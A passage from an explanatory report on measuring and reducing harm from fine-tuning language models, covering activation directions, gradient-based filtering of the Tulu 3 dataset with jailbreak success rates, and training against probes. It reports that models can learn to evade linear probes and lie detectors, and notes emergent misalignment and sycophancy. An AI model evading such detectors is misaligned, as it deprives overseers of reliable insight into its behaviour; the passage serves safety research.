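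The researchers froze the layers up to the one where they measured each feature, so that the feature's meaning would stay constant. In ordinary training, the direction that represents a trait may rotate, and a fixed measure could then miss an increase in the trait. The researchers recommend checking or recalibrating safety measures as training proceeds.

### Tracing harm to the training data

A model's activations before narrow fine-tuning can also partly predict how well aligned its answers to individual questions will be afterward. Zhang and colleagues found that predictions from these activations explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions. Such predictions could help a developer decide what to test, but they do not show whether one dataset is safer than another.

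Gradients are more useful for choosing data. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's weights. If a harmless-looking example has a gradient similar to that of a harmful answer, training on it may push the model toward harmful behavior. In October 2026, *Follow the Gradient* tested this on the insecure-code data that causes emergent misalignment.

One study compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples with those of harmful answers from an already misaligned model. A random insecure example was closer to the harmful answers than a random secure one 86.5 percent of the time in a Mistral model, but only 60.4 percent in a Qwen model, compared with 50 percent by chance. The test requires the misaligned model and its answers, so it can explain misalignment only after it has happened.

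Another experiment used gradients to filter data before training. The researchers scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by their similarity to a collection of unsafe answers. They removed the top-scoring 20 percent and trained three small models on the rest. For comparison, they had a language model rate the safety of each example's content and removed the lowest-rated 20 percent. The table gives the success rate of a jailbreak that adds an optimized string of tokens to a harmful request.

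| Model | All data | Filtered by content judge | Filtered by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

General ability remained about the same in most tests. The experiment is direct evidence that acting on the gradient measure can improve a safety outcome, and the gain appeared in three model families. The gradients came from a separate 600-million-parameter Qwen model, so a developer may not need to calculate them on the model being trained. But each model still complied with at least 30 percent of the attacks, and the experiment used only one collection of unsafe answers and did not test specific problems such as sycophancy.

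Weight changes are another possible measure. In Nghiem and colleagues' comparison, the total size of the weight change missed half of the dangerous checkpoints. The direction of the change may be more informative than its size, as it is for activations. Fierro and Roger have used arithmetic on weights to steer models, but steering a model is different from predicting whether a new fine-tuning run will make it unsafe.

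### Training against an internal measure

If a direction is associated with harmful behavior, a developer may want to penalize the projection onto it during training. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a multiple of an unwanted trait's score from the reward. This risks changing how the model represents the trait without changing its behavior. In the two-number example, dataset B moved the activations a long way without changing the projection, so a penalty on the projection would not discourage such a change.

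Experiments that train models against probes, which are small classifiers that read activations, have had mixed results. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reviews several. In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by penalizing a probe's predictions. In 2025, Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector in preference training and found that models could become either more honest or better at evading the detector, depending on the setup.

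The type of probe also matters. Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that models undergoing reinforcement learning could evade standard linear probes, while two other designs resisted evasion. One used attention to combine information across tokens, and the other used the highest reading on any token. Persona vectors and the seven trait directions are also linear measures, so models may be able to evade them too.

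Nghiem and colleagues monitored their measure but did not train against it, so their low error rates do not show how it would perform as a training target. A developer who adds a direction to the reward would need to test the model's behavior separately, and could also extract the direction again after training to see whether it has moved.
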